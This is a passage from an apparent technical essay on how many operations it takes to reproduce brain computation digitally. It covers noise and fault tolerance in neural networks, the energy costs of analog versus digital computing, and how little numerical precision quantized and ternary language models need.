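The theorem also does not restrict what a network can do with recent inputs. Maass and Sontag showed how to protect a feedforward network, in which signals never loop back, from noise. Scaling up its weights far enough makes the noise very unlikely to change the result, without adding units. With enough units, a noisy network can compute any yes-or-no function of the last hundred or even the last million inputs.

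Forgetting also makes the network easier to simulate. Ben-Hur and colleagues proved that if a network forgets its past in this way, a second network with slightly different probabilities of moving between states recognises the same language, because old errors fade along with old inputs. A computer could therefore divide each variable's range into small cells, draw the moves between cells with nearly the right probabilities, and give the right answers for strings of any length. The precision required is fixed, whereas simulating the noise-free network takes more precision with every step.

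### Computing with differential equations

These theorems describe networks that change in discrete steps, but a membrane potential changes continuously. In 1941 Claude Shannon described an idealised analog machine built from constants, adders, multipliers and integrators, which accumulate a signal over time. The machine solves differential equations in which each variable's rate of change is a polynomial in the variables. The equation for a leaky membrane with a constant input is one of the simplest such equations.

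Olivier Bournez summarises what mathematicians know about the power of analog machines in a section of the review *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez et al., 2026). Polynomial differential equations compute exactly the same functions as Turing machines if the machine may take longer to produce a more precise answer. Networks with exact real weights can compute more, but only because they rely on unlimited precision and noise-free constants. Bournez writes that if a computation has to withstand arbitrarily small disturbances, analog machines have exactly the power of Turing machines.

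Comparing speeds is harder, because multiplying every rate of change by ten gives the same solution in a tenth of the time. Theorists therefore measure the length of the path that the variables trace, which is the same however fast the variables move along it. A function can be computed in polynomial time on a Turing machine exactly when some polynomial differential equation computes it along a path of polynomial length. Memory corresponds to how precisely the variables must hold their values.

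This suggests that continuous dynamics don't give the brain extra computing power. Voltages and concentrations stay within narrow ranges and change at limited speeds, so the length of their path grows at most in proportion to time. Noise limits their precision, and therefore how much memory each variable can provide.

### Reliable circuits from unreliable parts

Noise can destroy memories, yet brains manage long chains of reasoning. John von Neumann addressed this puzzle in his 1952 lectures, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, which were published in 1956. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025) recounts that he guessed noisy parts could compute reliably because animal brains evidently do.

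His method is to carry each signal on several wires and alternate between computing and correcting. The correcting part is a majority gate, which outputs whichever value at least two of its three inputs have. If each input is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the gate itself flips its output with probability ε, the output is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3*p*² − 2*p*³)

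When the gate's error rate ε is 0.5%, one round of voting cuts a 5% error rate to 1.2%, and a second cuts it to 0.54%. The rate then levels off just above ε. That is low enough for the next computing stage, so errors don't build up however long the computation continues.

The method works only if the parts fail rarely enough. *Tight Limits on Nonlocality from Nontrivial Communication Complexity* (2018) gives 0.73% as the highest failure rate von Neumann's construction could tolerate. Later designs tolerate higher rates. For two-input gates whose outputs each feed only one other gate, *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (2007) gives the exact limit as (3 − √7)/4, or about 8.9%. Warren McCulloch, a pioneer of neural network theory, recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with his result because it required better neurons than he could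 expect in real brains.

Correcting for noise adds a modest overhead. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) reports that keeping the total error probability of a circuit of *N* gates at or below δ multiplies the number of gates by a factor proportional to log(*N*/δ). For an error probability of one in a million, the natural logarithm is 48 for 10^15 gates and 62 for a circuit a million times larger.

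### Error correction with grid cells

Von Neumann's gates make all-or-nothing errors, whereas a neuron's output can also be slightly off. Majority voting doesn't work on small continuous errors, and averaging many copies reduces them only slowly. *Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks* (Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proposed a better method based on grid cells, the position-tracking neurons whose activity repeats at regular intervals.

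Suppose four groups of grid cells repeat every 30, 40, 50 and 70 centimetres, and a rat stands at the 70-centimetre mark of a one-metre track marked every 10 centimetres. The groups signal the remainders 10, 30, 20 and 0. If noise changes the second signal from 30 to 10, the other three still fit the 70-centimetre mark. No other mark fits more than two of the four signals, so a decoder that picks the best match recovers the right position. The error probability falls exponentially with the number of groups.

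Earlier work assumed a noise-free decoder. Zlokapa and colleagues proved that the scheme still works if every neuron is noisy, including those in the decoder, provided the noise is below a threshold. Simulating *N* perfect logic gates then takes a number of neurons proportional to *N* log(*N*/δ), the same kind of overhead as von Neumann's. They also simulated a noisy network that multiplies two-bit numbers, and the number of neurons it needed followed the predicted formula.

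With 10 groups and 3,000 copies of each, the scheme tolerates noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 and a synaptic failure rate of about 70%. The team put the biological values at 0.5 and 50%, well inside these limits. But De Schutter's estimate implies an 80% failure rate, which is outside them. That doesn't rule out reliable computation, since a better construction might tolerate more failures.

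The number of neurons required is a stronger reason to doubt that the whole brain works this way. Ten groups with 3,000 copies each use 30,000 neurons to encode one value, so 10^11 neurons could encode only about 3 million values at a time. Zlokapa and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has verified fault-tolerant computation in the brain. If the brain did use such codes widely, the discount for redundant neurons could be much larger than tenfold.

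### Why the theorems give no operation count

The theorems answer the objection that the brain's continuous values put it beyond any finite number of operations, but they place almost no limits on what that number is. A thermostat and a supercomputer are both finite automata. One gigabyte of memory has 2^(8×10^9) possible states, and Maass and Orponen's result would hold for a brain with far fewer or far more.

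The theorems about running time are too coarse to narrow this down. Theorists treat two machines as equivalent if one can simulate the other with a polynomial increase in the number of steps, which can be large. Siegelmann and Sontag convert a network that runs for *T* steps into a logic circuit with a number of gates proportional to *T*³. For 1,000 steps, *T*³ is a million times larger than *T*, which in an estimate for the brain is the difference between 10^13 and 10^19 operations per second.

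The language classes do not depend on speed either. A network that updates once per second recognises the same languages as an identical one that updates a million times per second, though the faster one performs a million times as many operations per second.

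## The digital cost of reproducing an analog operation

Synaptic currents add together when they flow into the same neuron, while a digital circuit needs hundreds of transistors to add two numbers. An estimate in FLOP/s counts the arithmetic operations a circuit performs, not its transistors, so this difference doesn't make each analog step in the brain equivalent to hundreds of digital operations.

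### Addition on a wire

Sarpeshkar (1998), in *Analog Versus Digital*, compared how many components analog and digital circuits need for the same operation. When two currents flow into one wire, the wire carries their sum, so analog addition takes a single wire. Adding two 8-bit numbers digitally takes about 240 transistors. Multiplying two currents takes 4 to 8 transistors, while multiplying two 8-bit numbers in parallel digitally takes about 3,000.

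A digital adder works column by column, like addition on paper. Each column needs a full adder, a circuit of about 30 transistors that adds two bits and a carry, so the number of transistors grows in proportion to the number of bits, *n*. Digital multiplication resembles long multiplication. The circuit in *Implementation of a 8-bit Wallace Tree Multiplier* (2025) forms all the intermediate products, then adds them. Multiplying every bit of one number by every bit of the other gives 64 one-bit products for 8-bit numbers and *n*² in general.

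### The price of each extra bit

The analog circuit's advantage shrinks as precision rises, because thermal motion disturbs its signals. On a capacitor, a component that stores charge, this motion makes the voltage fluctuate with a variance of *kT*/*C*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* the absolute temperature and *C* the capacitance. A larger capacitor has less noise but takes more energy to charge, about *CV*² for a voltage range *V*. If the noise has to match the rounding error of an *n*-bit number, *V*² must be 12 × 4^*n* times the noise variance, which gives

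energy = 12*kT* × 4^*n*

Each extra bit of precision therefore quadruples the energy, even when the bit is gained by averaging repeated readings. Cressman and Sarpeshkar (2026) point out in *The Norton Theorem for Quantum Circuits and Systems* that going from 8-bit to 16-bit addition doubles the energy a digital adder needs, but multiplies the energy an analog adder limited by thermal noise needs by 65,536.

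At room temperature, *kT* is about 4.1×10^−21 joules. The table assumes that each one-bit cell of a digital circuit uses 1 femtojoule (10^−15 joules) per operation, a plausible figure for a recent chip.

| Bits | Analog, thermal minimum | Digital addition | Digital multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0008 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.013 | 4 | 16 |
| 8 | 3.3 | 8 | 64 |
| 12 | 830 | 12 | 144 |

*Energy per operation in femtojoules*

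The analog circuit uses less energy than the digital one for addition up to about 8.7 bits and for multiplication up to about 10.5 bits. Different assumptions would shift these crossover points, but the analog circuit would still use more energy at high enough precision, because its energy grows as 4^*n*, while digital energy grows as *n* for addition and *n*² for multiplication.

Real analog circuits use far more than the thermal minimum, partly because their amplifiers need power. At 100 times the minimum, the crossovers drop to about 5 bits for addition and 6.5 for multiplication. Differences between components that should be identical also limit precision. An article in ACM Queue explains that larger components match better but use more power. Unlike thermal noise, a mismatch is a fixed error that engineers can measure and correct.

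Sarpeshkar (2014), in *Analog synthetic biology*, found a similar crossover for a hypothetical adder made of genes in a yeast cell. In the analog version, two genes produce the same protein, and the amount of protein represents the sum. The digital version needs 163 logic gates for 10-bit numbers, and each gate represents a 1 by keeping about 20,000 protein molecules in the cell. The analog version uses less energy up to nearly 10 bits, at which point a single adder uses almost the cell's entire energy supply. If 2,000 molecules were enough for a 1, the crossover would drop to about 7 bits, though the gates would make more errors. Feedback that corrects analog errors raises the crossover, as does a task that needs few analog parts.

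Koch's upper estimate for the precision of neural variables was 6 to 7 bits, and many neural signals carry far fewer. Analog processing may well save the brain energy at such low precision, but an addition still counts as one operation, however little energy it uses.

### Many moderately precise wires

Sarpeshkar concluded in a 1998 paper that the most efficient design is a hybrid that spreads the information over many interacting wires, each with a moderate signal-to-noise ratio. Cressman and Sarpeshkar illustrate this with a circuit that has to detect when 4,096 pulses have arrived, which takes 12 bits of precision. A digital counter uses twelve one-bit units. An analog counter can add a little charge to one capacitor at each pulse, but it has to distinguish 4,095 increments from 4,096.

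The hybrid counter has three capacitors with 16 levels each. The first fills up after 16 pulses, sends a pulse to the second and resets. The second does the same after 16 of those pulses, and the third fills up at pulse 4,096. By the thermal-noise formula, the three small capacitors together need about 1/22,000 of the capacitance of the large one. Each unit works much like an integrate-and-fire neuron. Sarpeshkar's group has built an adder of this type on a chip, using four 4-bit units to add 16-bit numbers.

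A hybrid circuit also has to restore its signals periodically, because noise builds up from one analog stage to the next. Suppose each stage adds noise with a standard deviation of 2% of the range, and the signal can take five values spaced 25% apart. After 24 stages, the noise reaches 9.8%, and an observer would misread a middle value about 20% of the time. If the circuit resets the signal to the nearest of the five values after every fourth stage, the total error rate is about 1%. Restoring the signal after every stage would reduce errors further but require four times as many restoring circuits.

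Sarpeshkar thinks the brain probably computes with a hybrid of analog sums inside cells and all-or-nothing spikes between them. He infers this from engineering, and nobody has shown that the brain divides its work as an optimal circuit would. If he is right, a digital model can use low precision at each step, but it has to represent the interactions between units.

### What analog chips achieve

Engineers build analog accelerators mainly for the multiplications and additions in artificial neural networks. A common design is the crossbar, a grid of wires with a small resistive device at each crossing. The inputs are voltages on the rows, and the weights are the conductances of the devices. The current through each device equals voltage times conductance, and the currents in each column add up. A grid with 256 rows and 256 columns performs 65,536 multiply-accumulate operations (MACs) at once.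 Garg, Lou and colleagues (2021) report in *Dynamic Precision Analog Computing for Neural Networks* that analog processors can be more than 100 times as energy-efficient as digital ones, but only at low precision.

When the rest of the machine is digital, converting signals can easily erase that advantage. The grid needs 256 digital-to-analog conversions for its inputs and 256 analog-to-digital conversions for its outputs, or one conversion per 128 MACs. If each conversion uses 1,000 femtojoules, conversion adds about 8 femtojoules per MAC. A 16-by-16 grid performs only 8 MACs per conversion, which adds 125 femtojoules per MAC, more than the 64 femtojoules listed in the table for an 8-bit digital multiplication. In one published design, the converters and sensing circuits used more than 90% of the power.

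Garg and colleagues simulated the effect of analog noise on ResNet50, a trained network that classifies images. They added thermal noise to each layer, then replaced it with rounding error of the same variance. The network's accuracy was 75.5% without noise, 71.2% with noise equivalent to an average of 4.3 bits, and 70.0% with the matching rounding. The results for noise and rounding agreed less well below 4 bits, but for this network, effective bits are a good guide to how well a digital version of a noisy analog machine will perform.

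The team also proposed increasing precision by repeating the same noisy operation and averaging the results, so that four repetitions add one bit. Some networks needed 34 times as much energy per MAC as others, a difference of about 2.5 bits. Layers also differ in the precision they need, and setting it separately for each layer saved up to 89% of the energy for image networks and 24% for the language model BERT. In a simulated optical processor, ResNet50 then needed only 0.0027 femtojoules of light per MAC. This figure leaves out optical losses, memory and data movement, so it is a lower limit on the energy a working chip would need.

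Other analog computers solve differential equations. The basic example in the review by Ulmann and colleagues has the same form as the equation for a leaky membrane without input. An analog computer solves it with one integrator whose output feeds back to its input. Recent single-chip systems can run such integrations more than a million times faster than real time, so a membrane's 20-millisecond decay would take at most 20 nanoseconds. A digital program still needs about 5 FLOP per simulated millisecond regardless of the chip's speed, although a faster chip requires a faster digital computer to keep up with it.

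### Cannell's 100,000 charge carriers

In the essay *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell uses the link between noise and precision to argue that synapses work close to the physical limits on energy. An analog signal consists of many separate carriers, such as ions or electrons, and each one crosses or fails to cross partly by chance. The precision is the logarithm of the number of carriers, *N*, minus the entropy of their random variation. At the brain's voltages of about 70 millivolts, Cannell puts each carrier's error probability at 0.06 or more. With that value the formula simplifies to

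bits ≈ log₂ *N* − ½ log₂ *N* = ½ log₂ *N*

A multiplication with 8-bit precision therefore takes about 2^16, or 65,536, carriers, which Cannell rounds to 100,000. He adds that roughly this many ions enter the receiving cell in a typical synaptic transmission, and calculates that all the brain's synaptic operations together need at least 0.1 to 1 watts. A digital 8-bit multiplier would need roughly as many elementary devices and wire segments, so Cannell places the crossover between analog and digital near 8 bits.

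The result depends heavily on the choice of 8 bits. The same formula gives about 700 carriers for the 4.7 bits that Bartol and colleagues found in spine sizes, and 256 for 4 bits. Cannell accepts that most synapses are less precise than 8 bits, but argues that the most precise ones dominate the average energy because energy use rises steeply with precision.

A longer reply, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, disputes the energy calculation, including the claim that erasing a bit reliably takes many times the theoretical minimum. Other critics find it implausible that a synapse is near any limit when it releases thousands of transmitter molecules and lets in thousands of ions, all of which the cells must later pump back. They also object that Cannell confuses the computation needed to model a synapse with the computation a synapse performs. Simulating a container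 of gas might take 10^15 FLOP/s, but nobody would say the gas performs 10^15 FLOP/s.

Random release is a further problem for the argument because the formula assumes that the carriers vary independently. At a synapse, thousands of ions cross when a packet of transmitter is released and almost none cross otherwise, so the noise depends mainly on the number of packets. A single event at a synapse with one unreliable release site is far below 8-bit precision, however many ions it involves.

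Even if Cannell is right about energy, the operation count barely changes. The essay treats each synaptic event as one analog multiplication or a few operations. Physically performing that operation requires the 100,000 carriers, just as a digital multiplication requires thousands of transistors.

### Gates or arithmetic

The digital equivalent of an analog device can be measured in gates or in arithmetic operations. The two counts differ enormously because a computer can reuse its gates. At a clock rate of 1 gigahertz, an adder that finishes one addition per tick performs 10^9 additions per second, so about 100,000 adders could add the weights for 10^14 spike arrivals per second. At 240 transistors each, they would contain 24 million transistors, far fewer than the number of synapses in the brain. Memory and wiring would need many more transistors, but a FLOP/s figure doesn't measure those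 requirements.

Carlsmith shows how far wrong an estimate can go if it counts parts, using Nvidia's V100 graphics chip as an example. The chip has about 2×10^10 transistors and a clock rate of about 10^9 ticks per second. Someone who didn't know how it worked might allow one FLOP per transistor per tick:

2×10^10 transistors × 10^9 ticks per second = 2×10^19 FLOP/s

The chip's real capacity is about 10^14 FLOP/s, so this estimate is 200,000 times too high. Each arithmetic unit contains thousands of transistors, and many other transistors store data, move it or control the chip.

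Simulating a machine's parts can take far more computation than reproducing what the machine does. Carlsmith describes a simulation of every transistor in the 6502, an early microprocessor with a clock rate of about 1 megahertz. On a computer running at about 1 gigahertz, the simulated chip ran at only 1 kilohertz, so each simulated clock cycle took about a million of the computer's own cycles. A program that reproduces only the 6502's instructions needs far fewer.

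These examples don't justify dividing a brain estimate by 200,000. *structural estimates of human computation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, divides an energy-based figure of 1.7×10^24 logical operations per second for the brain by the V100's ratio of transistors to FLOP, which gives 8.5×10^18 FLOP/s. But that ratio describes the layout of one chip. Using Sarpeshkar's 3,000 transistors for a bare 8-bit multiplier instead gives 5.7×10^20, and neither ratio has any known connection to neurons.

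Estimates of the brain's computation usually count spike arrivals, which may be closer to an adder's inputs than to its transistors. Nobody knows whether that is the right level. As Carlsmith notes, someone who doesn't understand how a V100 GPU processes information could not correct the estimate from 2×10^19 to 10^14. A model at the wrong level could also leave out something essential, which would make the operation count too low.

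### Processes that are easy for a cell but laborious for a computer

Carlsmith also takes seriously the opposite worry, that the brain may rely on analog processes that use little energy in a cell but take many operations to simulate. For example, a gap junction lets current flow directly between two neurons. The current flows all the time, so a program may have to update the connection at every time step. With 1-millisecond steps, one gap junction then needs as many updates as 1,000 ordinary synapses that each receive one spike per second. If the brain had 10^14 such synapses, adding 10^11 gap junctions, or about one per neuron, would double the number of updates. Carlsmith's impression is that gap junctions are much less common than chemical synapses and play a minor role in information processing.

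Electric fields could require even more computation. Active neurons produce weak fields that slightly shift the voltage of their neighbours, and a program would have to divide the brain's volume into small cubes to calculate them. A volume of 1.2 litres contains 1.2×10^12 cubes with sides of 10 micrometres. At an optimistic 10 FLOP per cube per millisecond, calculating the fields takes 1.2×10^16 FLOP/s, and cubes with sides of 1 micrometre raise this to 1.2×10^19 FLOP/s. However, the fields seem to change the membrane potential by less than 0.5 millivolts, compared with about 15 millivolts between rest and threshold. They also affect groups of cells, so a coarse grid might be enough if they matter at all.

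Random chemical reactions may also take many digital operations to reproduce. The standard exact method simulates one reaction at a time, so the amount of computation grows with the number of reactions. Cressman and Sarpeshkar report that an analog chip can simulate such reactions on a few milliwatts by using the natural randomness of currents in its transistors, and they argue that digital computers are very poorly suited to this task. If a brain model drew a random number for each of Cannell's 100,000 ions at every spike arrival, 10^14 arrivals per second would require 10^19 draws per second.

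The sum of 100,000 independent yes-or-no outcomes follows a normal distribution almost exactly, so a simulation can replace them all with one random draw from that distribution. The number of digital operations needed depends on whether such a shortcut exists, not on how many physical events occur. Shortcuts also exist for membrane leaks, synaptic currents that simply add, and the random release of transmitter. They are harder to find where many variables influence one another nonlinearly, as in dendrites with NMDA receptors or the chemistry of learning. In those cases, an estimate of a few FLOP per spike arrival could be much too low. Carlsmith still finds the reasons to expect a smaller total more convincing than the reasons to expect a larger one.

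## How little precision artificial neural networks need

If neural signals carry only a few effective bits, a digital model of the brain might need only low-precision numbers. Artificial neural networks offer a way to test this, because engineers can change the precision of every number in a network and measure how its performance changes. They call lowering the precision "quantization" and do it mainly to save memory, time and energy.

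### Scale, round, compute, rescale

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, describe the usual procedure for integers. Suppose an artificial neuron has the weights 0.42, −0.70, 0.13 and 0.04 and receives the inputs 0.50, 0.20, 1.27 and 0.90. The exact weighted sum is 0.271. With 4-bit weights, which can be whole numbers from −8 to 7, and 8-bit inputs, a program works in four steps:

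1. Scale: it multiplies the weights by 10, so that the largest becomes −7 and the others 4.2, 1.3 and 0.4. It multiplies the inputs by 100.
2. Round: the weights become 4, −7, 1 and 0, and the inputs 50, 20, 127 and 90.
3. Compute: 4 × 50 − 7 × 20 + 1 × 127 + 0 × 90 = 187.
4. Rescale: it divides by 10 × 100, which gives 0.187.

The result is 31% too low because all the rounding errors happen to reduce the sum. In a layer with thousands of weights, errors in both directions partly cancel. With 8-bit weights, the example would give 0.272.

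A "4-bit" network rarely uses 4 bits for everything. In the example, the weights have 4 bits and the activations, the values that pass from one layer to the next, have 8. The running sum needs more bits than either. With 4,096 inputs instead of four, it could reach about 3.6 million, which takes 23 bits including the sign. Programs often keep the sum in 32 bits. *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* (Georganas, Heinecke and Dubey, 2026) describes some software that does this. Training usually needs finer values still, because it makes small updates to the weights.

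In a model of the brain, a spike is a one-bit activation and the membrane potential takes the place of the running sum. A network working with 4-bit weights therefore doesn't justify storing membrane potentials in 4 bits. Activations also tolerate less rounding than weights. Kumar and colleagues found that training language models often failed with 3-bit activations but remained stable with 3-bit weights.

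One very large weight can spoil the scaling step. If the second weight in the example were −7.0, the scale factor would be 1 and the other three weights would round to zero. Newer formats avoid this by giving each small block of numbers its own scale. *QATFactory* (2026), a framework for training quantized models, supports two such formats, MXFP4 and NVFP4. Both store each number as a 4-bit floating-point value, which can be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6 with a plus or minus sign. MXFP4 adds an 8-bit scale for every 32 numbers, so it uses an average of 4.25 bits per number. NVFP4 adds an 8-bit scale for every 16 numbers, which brings the average to 4.5 bits, plus one scale for the whole array.

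### Binary and ternary networks

In 2016 Mohammad Rastegari and colleagues introduced XNOR-Net, an image-recognition network whose weights and activations could be limited to +1 and −1. Multiplying two such values only requires checking whether they match, and the products can be added up by counting the matches. *BitNet* (2023) applied one-bit weights to transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

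Its successor, BitNet b1.58, uses ternary weights, which can be −1, 0 or +1. The name refers to the 1.58 bits needed to encode three values, which is the base-2 logarithm of 3. To convert the four weights in the example, a program divides them by their average size, 0.3225, and rounds to the nearest allowed value, which gives 1, −1, 0 and 0. The neuron then adds the first input, subtracts the second and skips the other two. The rescaled result is 0.097 instead of 0.271, so rounding weights that were trained at full precision can badly distort the output. BitNet applies the rounding throughout training, so the training process can find weights that work when rounded.

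The largest open model of this line was trained by Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), who describe it in *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report*. It has 2 billion parameters, 8-bit activations and a training set of 4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The team compared it with Qwen2.5 1.5B, a conventional model, and with a version of Qwen whose weights had been rounded to 4 bits after training:

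| | BitNet, ternary | Qwen, 16-bit | Qwen, rounded to 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 4 trillion | 18 trillion | 18 trillion |
| Memory, excluding word tables | 0.4 GB | 2.6 GB | 0.7 GB |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 53.2% | 60.3% | 58.1% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 58.4% | 56.8% | 50.6% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 53.5% | 50.1% | 47.8% |

Over a wider set of benchmarks, BitNet averaged 54.2 and the 16-bit Qwen 55.2, while four other conventional models of similar size averaged 42 to 49. The models differ in size, design and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of precision. *When are 1.58 bits enough?* (Nielsen, Galke and Schneider-Kamp, 2024) found that ternary training also matched 16- or 32-bit training in several other kinds of network, including simple layered networks and networks that process graphs.

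Converting a finished network to ternary weights works less well than training with ternary weights from the start. On eleven benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model converted after training averaged 49.8, while the much smaller BitNet averaged 60.7.

By September 2026, ternary models had become much larger. Georganas and colleagues examined 29 of them, including Bonsai with 27 billion parameters, the reasoning model Maple with 20 billion, and a converted Qwen3 with 235 billion. Programs commonly store each ternary weight in 2 bits, or pack five into a byte at about 1.6 bits each. Between 30% and 51% of the models' weights were zero, and a format that exploits these zeros reduced one model's storage to 1.485 bits per weight, excluding scales.

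In principle, a program could also skip every zero weight and avoid up to half of the additions. The software that Georganas and colleagues tested instead unpacks the weights into 8- or 16-bit numbers and uses ordinary multiply-add instructions. It runs faster because the processor fetches less data, but it performs the same number of operations.

### Number formats in late 2026

Several leading open models now use 8-bit or 4-bit weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, is labeled "8-bit precision" on Hugging Face, the site that distributes it. The model ranked first among open models on the Agent Arena leaderboard in November 2026, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026). Its weights would take up about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese benchmark for AI agents, lists 8-bit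 versions of two other large models, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-397B.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with subnetworks called experts, only a few of which it uses for each token. The experts' weights take up much of the model's memory. The model stores these weights in MXFP4, a 4-bit format, and the program converts them to 8-bit numbers before multiplying.

Engineers usually vary the precision within a model. For the 4-bit version of *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a search program chose 4, 8 or 16 bits for each type of operation, keeping the average at or below 4.75 bits. It chose 4 bits for all the experts that the model selects token by token, but 8 or 16 for the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of a text.

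A later model in the series lost little accuracy with such a mixture. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares the 16-bit model with its NVFP4 version on 13 benchmarks. The 4-bit version scored 0.15 percentage points lower on average. Its largest loss was 2.4 points, on tasks in a computer terminal, and its largest gain was 1.9 points. Both versions solved 52.2% of the programming problems in SWE-Bench Verified.

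4-bit arithmetic also works for much of training, not just for running finished models. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reported the first 4-bit training of a model with billions of parameters on several trillion tokens, with accuracy comparable to 8-bit training. NVIDIA then used the format to train *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), with 550 billion parameters, on 20 trillion tokens. At three points during the run, engineers switched a copy of the model to 16 bits and continued training it on 74 billion tokens. The 4-bit model's loss, a measure of error in predicting the next token, was on average less than 0.4% higher than that of the 16-bit copies.

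NVIDIA kept the last 16 of the 108 layers, the attention layers and several other parts in higher precision. Such exceptions seem necessary at present. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 and 30 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. With the last 15% of the layers at 16 bits, the final losses were less than 1.2% and 0.81% above those of fully 16-bit models. When they put every layer of the smaller model in 4 bits, training failed after about 300 billion tokens. The ranking of methods didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, so short low-precision experiments can be misleading.

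### Trading bits for parameters

Kumar and colleagues trained 465 small language models at different precisions and found that using fewer bits had much the same effect as removing parameters. For *N* parameters with *P*-bit weights, they define an effective parameter count:

*N*_eff = *N* × (1 − *e*^(−*P*/γ))

The constant γ describes how sensitive the network is to rounding. The effective count replaces *N* in a standard formula for a model trained on *D* tokens:

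loss = *A* × *N*_eff^(−α) + *B* × *D*^(−β) + *E*

*A*, *B*, *E*, α and β are constants fitted to the results. In the fitted version for weights, the exponent is 0.30 − *P*/2.67. At 4 bits, a parameter then counts as 0.70 of a parameter with unlimited precision. To match a 16-bit model with a billion parameters, a 4-bit model needs 1.43 billion:

| Bits per weight | Effective share | Parameters needed | Memory for weights |
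|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 99.7% | 1.00 billion | 2.00 GB |
| 8 | 93% | 1.07 billion | 1.07 GB |
| 4 | 70% | 1.43 billion | 0.72 GB |
| 3 | 56% | 1.78 billion | 0.67 GB |

The 4-bit model uses 64% less memory, but it has 43% more parameters and therefore performs about 43% more multiply-accumulates per token. Lower precision can raise an estimate in FLOP/s, since 4-bit and 16-bit operations are counted equally.

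Activations and the values that attention keeps in memory each have a similar factor, and the three factors multiply. With everything at 8 bits, a model needs 1.2 times as many parameters as at 16 bits. At 4 bits it needs 5.2 times as many, which outweighs the saving on each operation. Kumar and colleagues concluded that 7 to 8 bits make the best use of a fixed amount of computing hardware.

*QuEST* (2025) moves that optimum to about 4 bits with a better way to train quantized networks, which remains stable even with 1-bit weights and activations. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) finds that Kumar's formula deviates substantially from results with low-precision floating-point numbers. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) keeps the idea of an effective parameter count but includes the bits used for block scales. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*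 (2026) begins to derive such laws mathematically for a much simpler model, and describes current understanding as mainly empirical. The number of bits a network needs evidently depends on the quantization method, so a figure from any one method is only an upper limit.

A small difference in loss can also correspond to a large difference in effective size. Kumar's constants imply that a 550-billion-parameter model that lost four fifths of its effective parameters would have a loss only about 0.3% higher, because loss depends little on size in models that large. This estimate extrapolates the formula to models hundreds of times larger than any the team tested, but it is a reason not to treat NVIDIA's small gap as proof that 4-bit training loses almost no effective parameters.

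Kumar and colleagues also studied models rounded only after training. By their fitted constants, removing one bit multiplies the increase in loss from rounding by about 5.4, and training on ten times as much data multiplies it by about 3.2. They suggest that longer training packs more information into the weights, which makes rounding more harmful.

### How many bits a parameter stores

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) directly measured how much information a model's parameters can hold. They trained models on random data, which contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. The amount memorised grew with the dataset until it levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter in models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters.

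Other methods give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares the result with an earlier estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured a lower limit of 2.0 bits per parameter in a small add-on to a language model. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found 0.78 to 0.83 bits when small transformers memorised random labels.

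All these values are far below the 16 or 32 bits in which programs usually store a parameter during training, which helps explain why rounding does so little damage. A ternary weight can hold at most 1.58 bits, so a ternary network would need at least 2.3 times as many parameters as the models Morris and colleagues tested to memorise the same amount of random data. BitNet's results don't show whether limited storage held it back. It answered fewer trivia questions correctly than Qwen (33.6% against 38.4%), as we would expect if it lacked storage. But it also trailed on MATH-500, a test of harder mathematics (43.4% against 53.0%), and Qwen had trained on more than four times as much text.

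As with synapses, the number of bits a parameter stores doesn't determine how many it needs when the network runs.

### Why learning needs finer values than running

Training changes weights in tiny steps. Suppose a weight is 0.4, the format allows only multiples of 0.1, and each training step should add 0.001. If the program rounds to the nearest allowed value after every step, the weight returns to 0.4 each time and the network never learns.

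The usual remedy is to keep a hidden, high-precision copy of each weight. The network computes with the rounded weight while the updates accumulate in the hidden copy. After about 50 steps the hidden copy passes 0.45, and the rounded weight switches to 0.5.

Finding the right update is also difficult, because a small change in the hidden weight usually leaves the rounded weight unchanged and so seems to have no effect on the output. Programs therefore calculate the update for the rounded weight and apply it to the hidden one as if the rounding hadn't happened, a method called the straight-through estimator. DeepSeek-V4 uses it to adapt its 4-bit experts, with 32-bit hidden weights. BitNet's hidden weights have 16 bits, and users who only run the model don't need them.

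Even 16 bits can be too few to record small changes to a weight. In BF16, the 16-bit format that BitNet and many other models use, representable values just above 1 are 0.0078 apart, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 has no effect. *Lost in the bf16 Cast* (2026) describes a related failure in ternary models, where converting the hidden weights to BF16 after gentle fine-tuning can undo most of the changes to the ternary weights.

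With stochastic rounding, the program doesn't need the hidden copy. In the example, it would raise the weight from 0.4 to 0.5 with a probability of 1% at each step. After 50 steps the average is 0.45, as it should be, but the standard deviation is 0.07, so training changes individual weights noisily.

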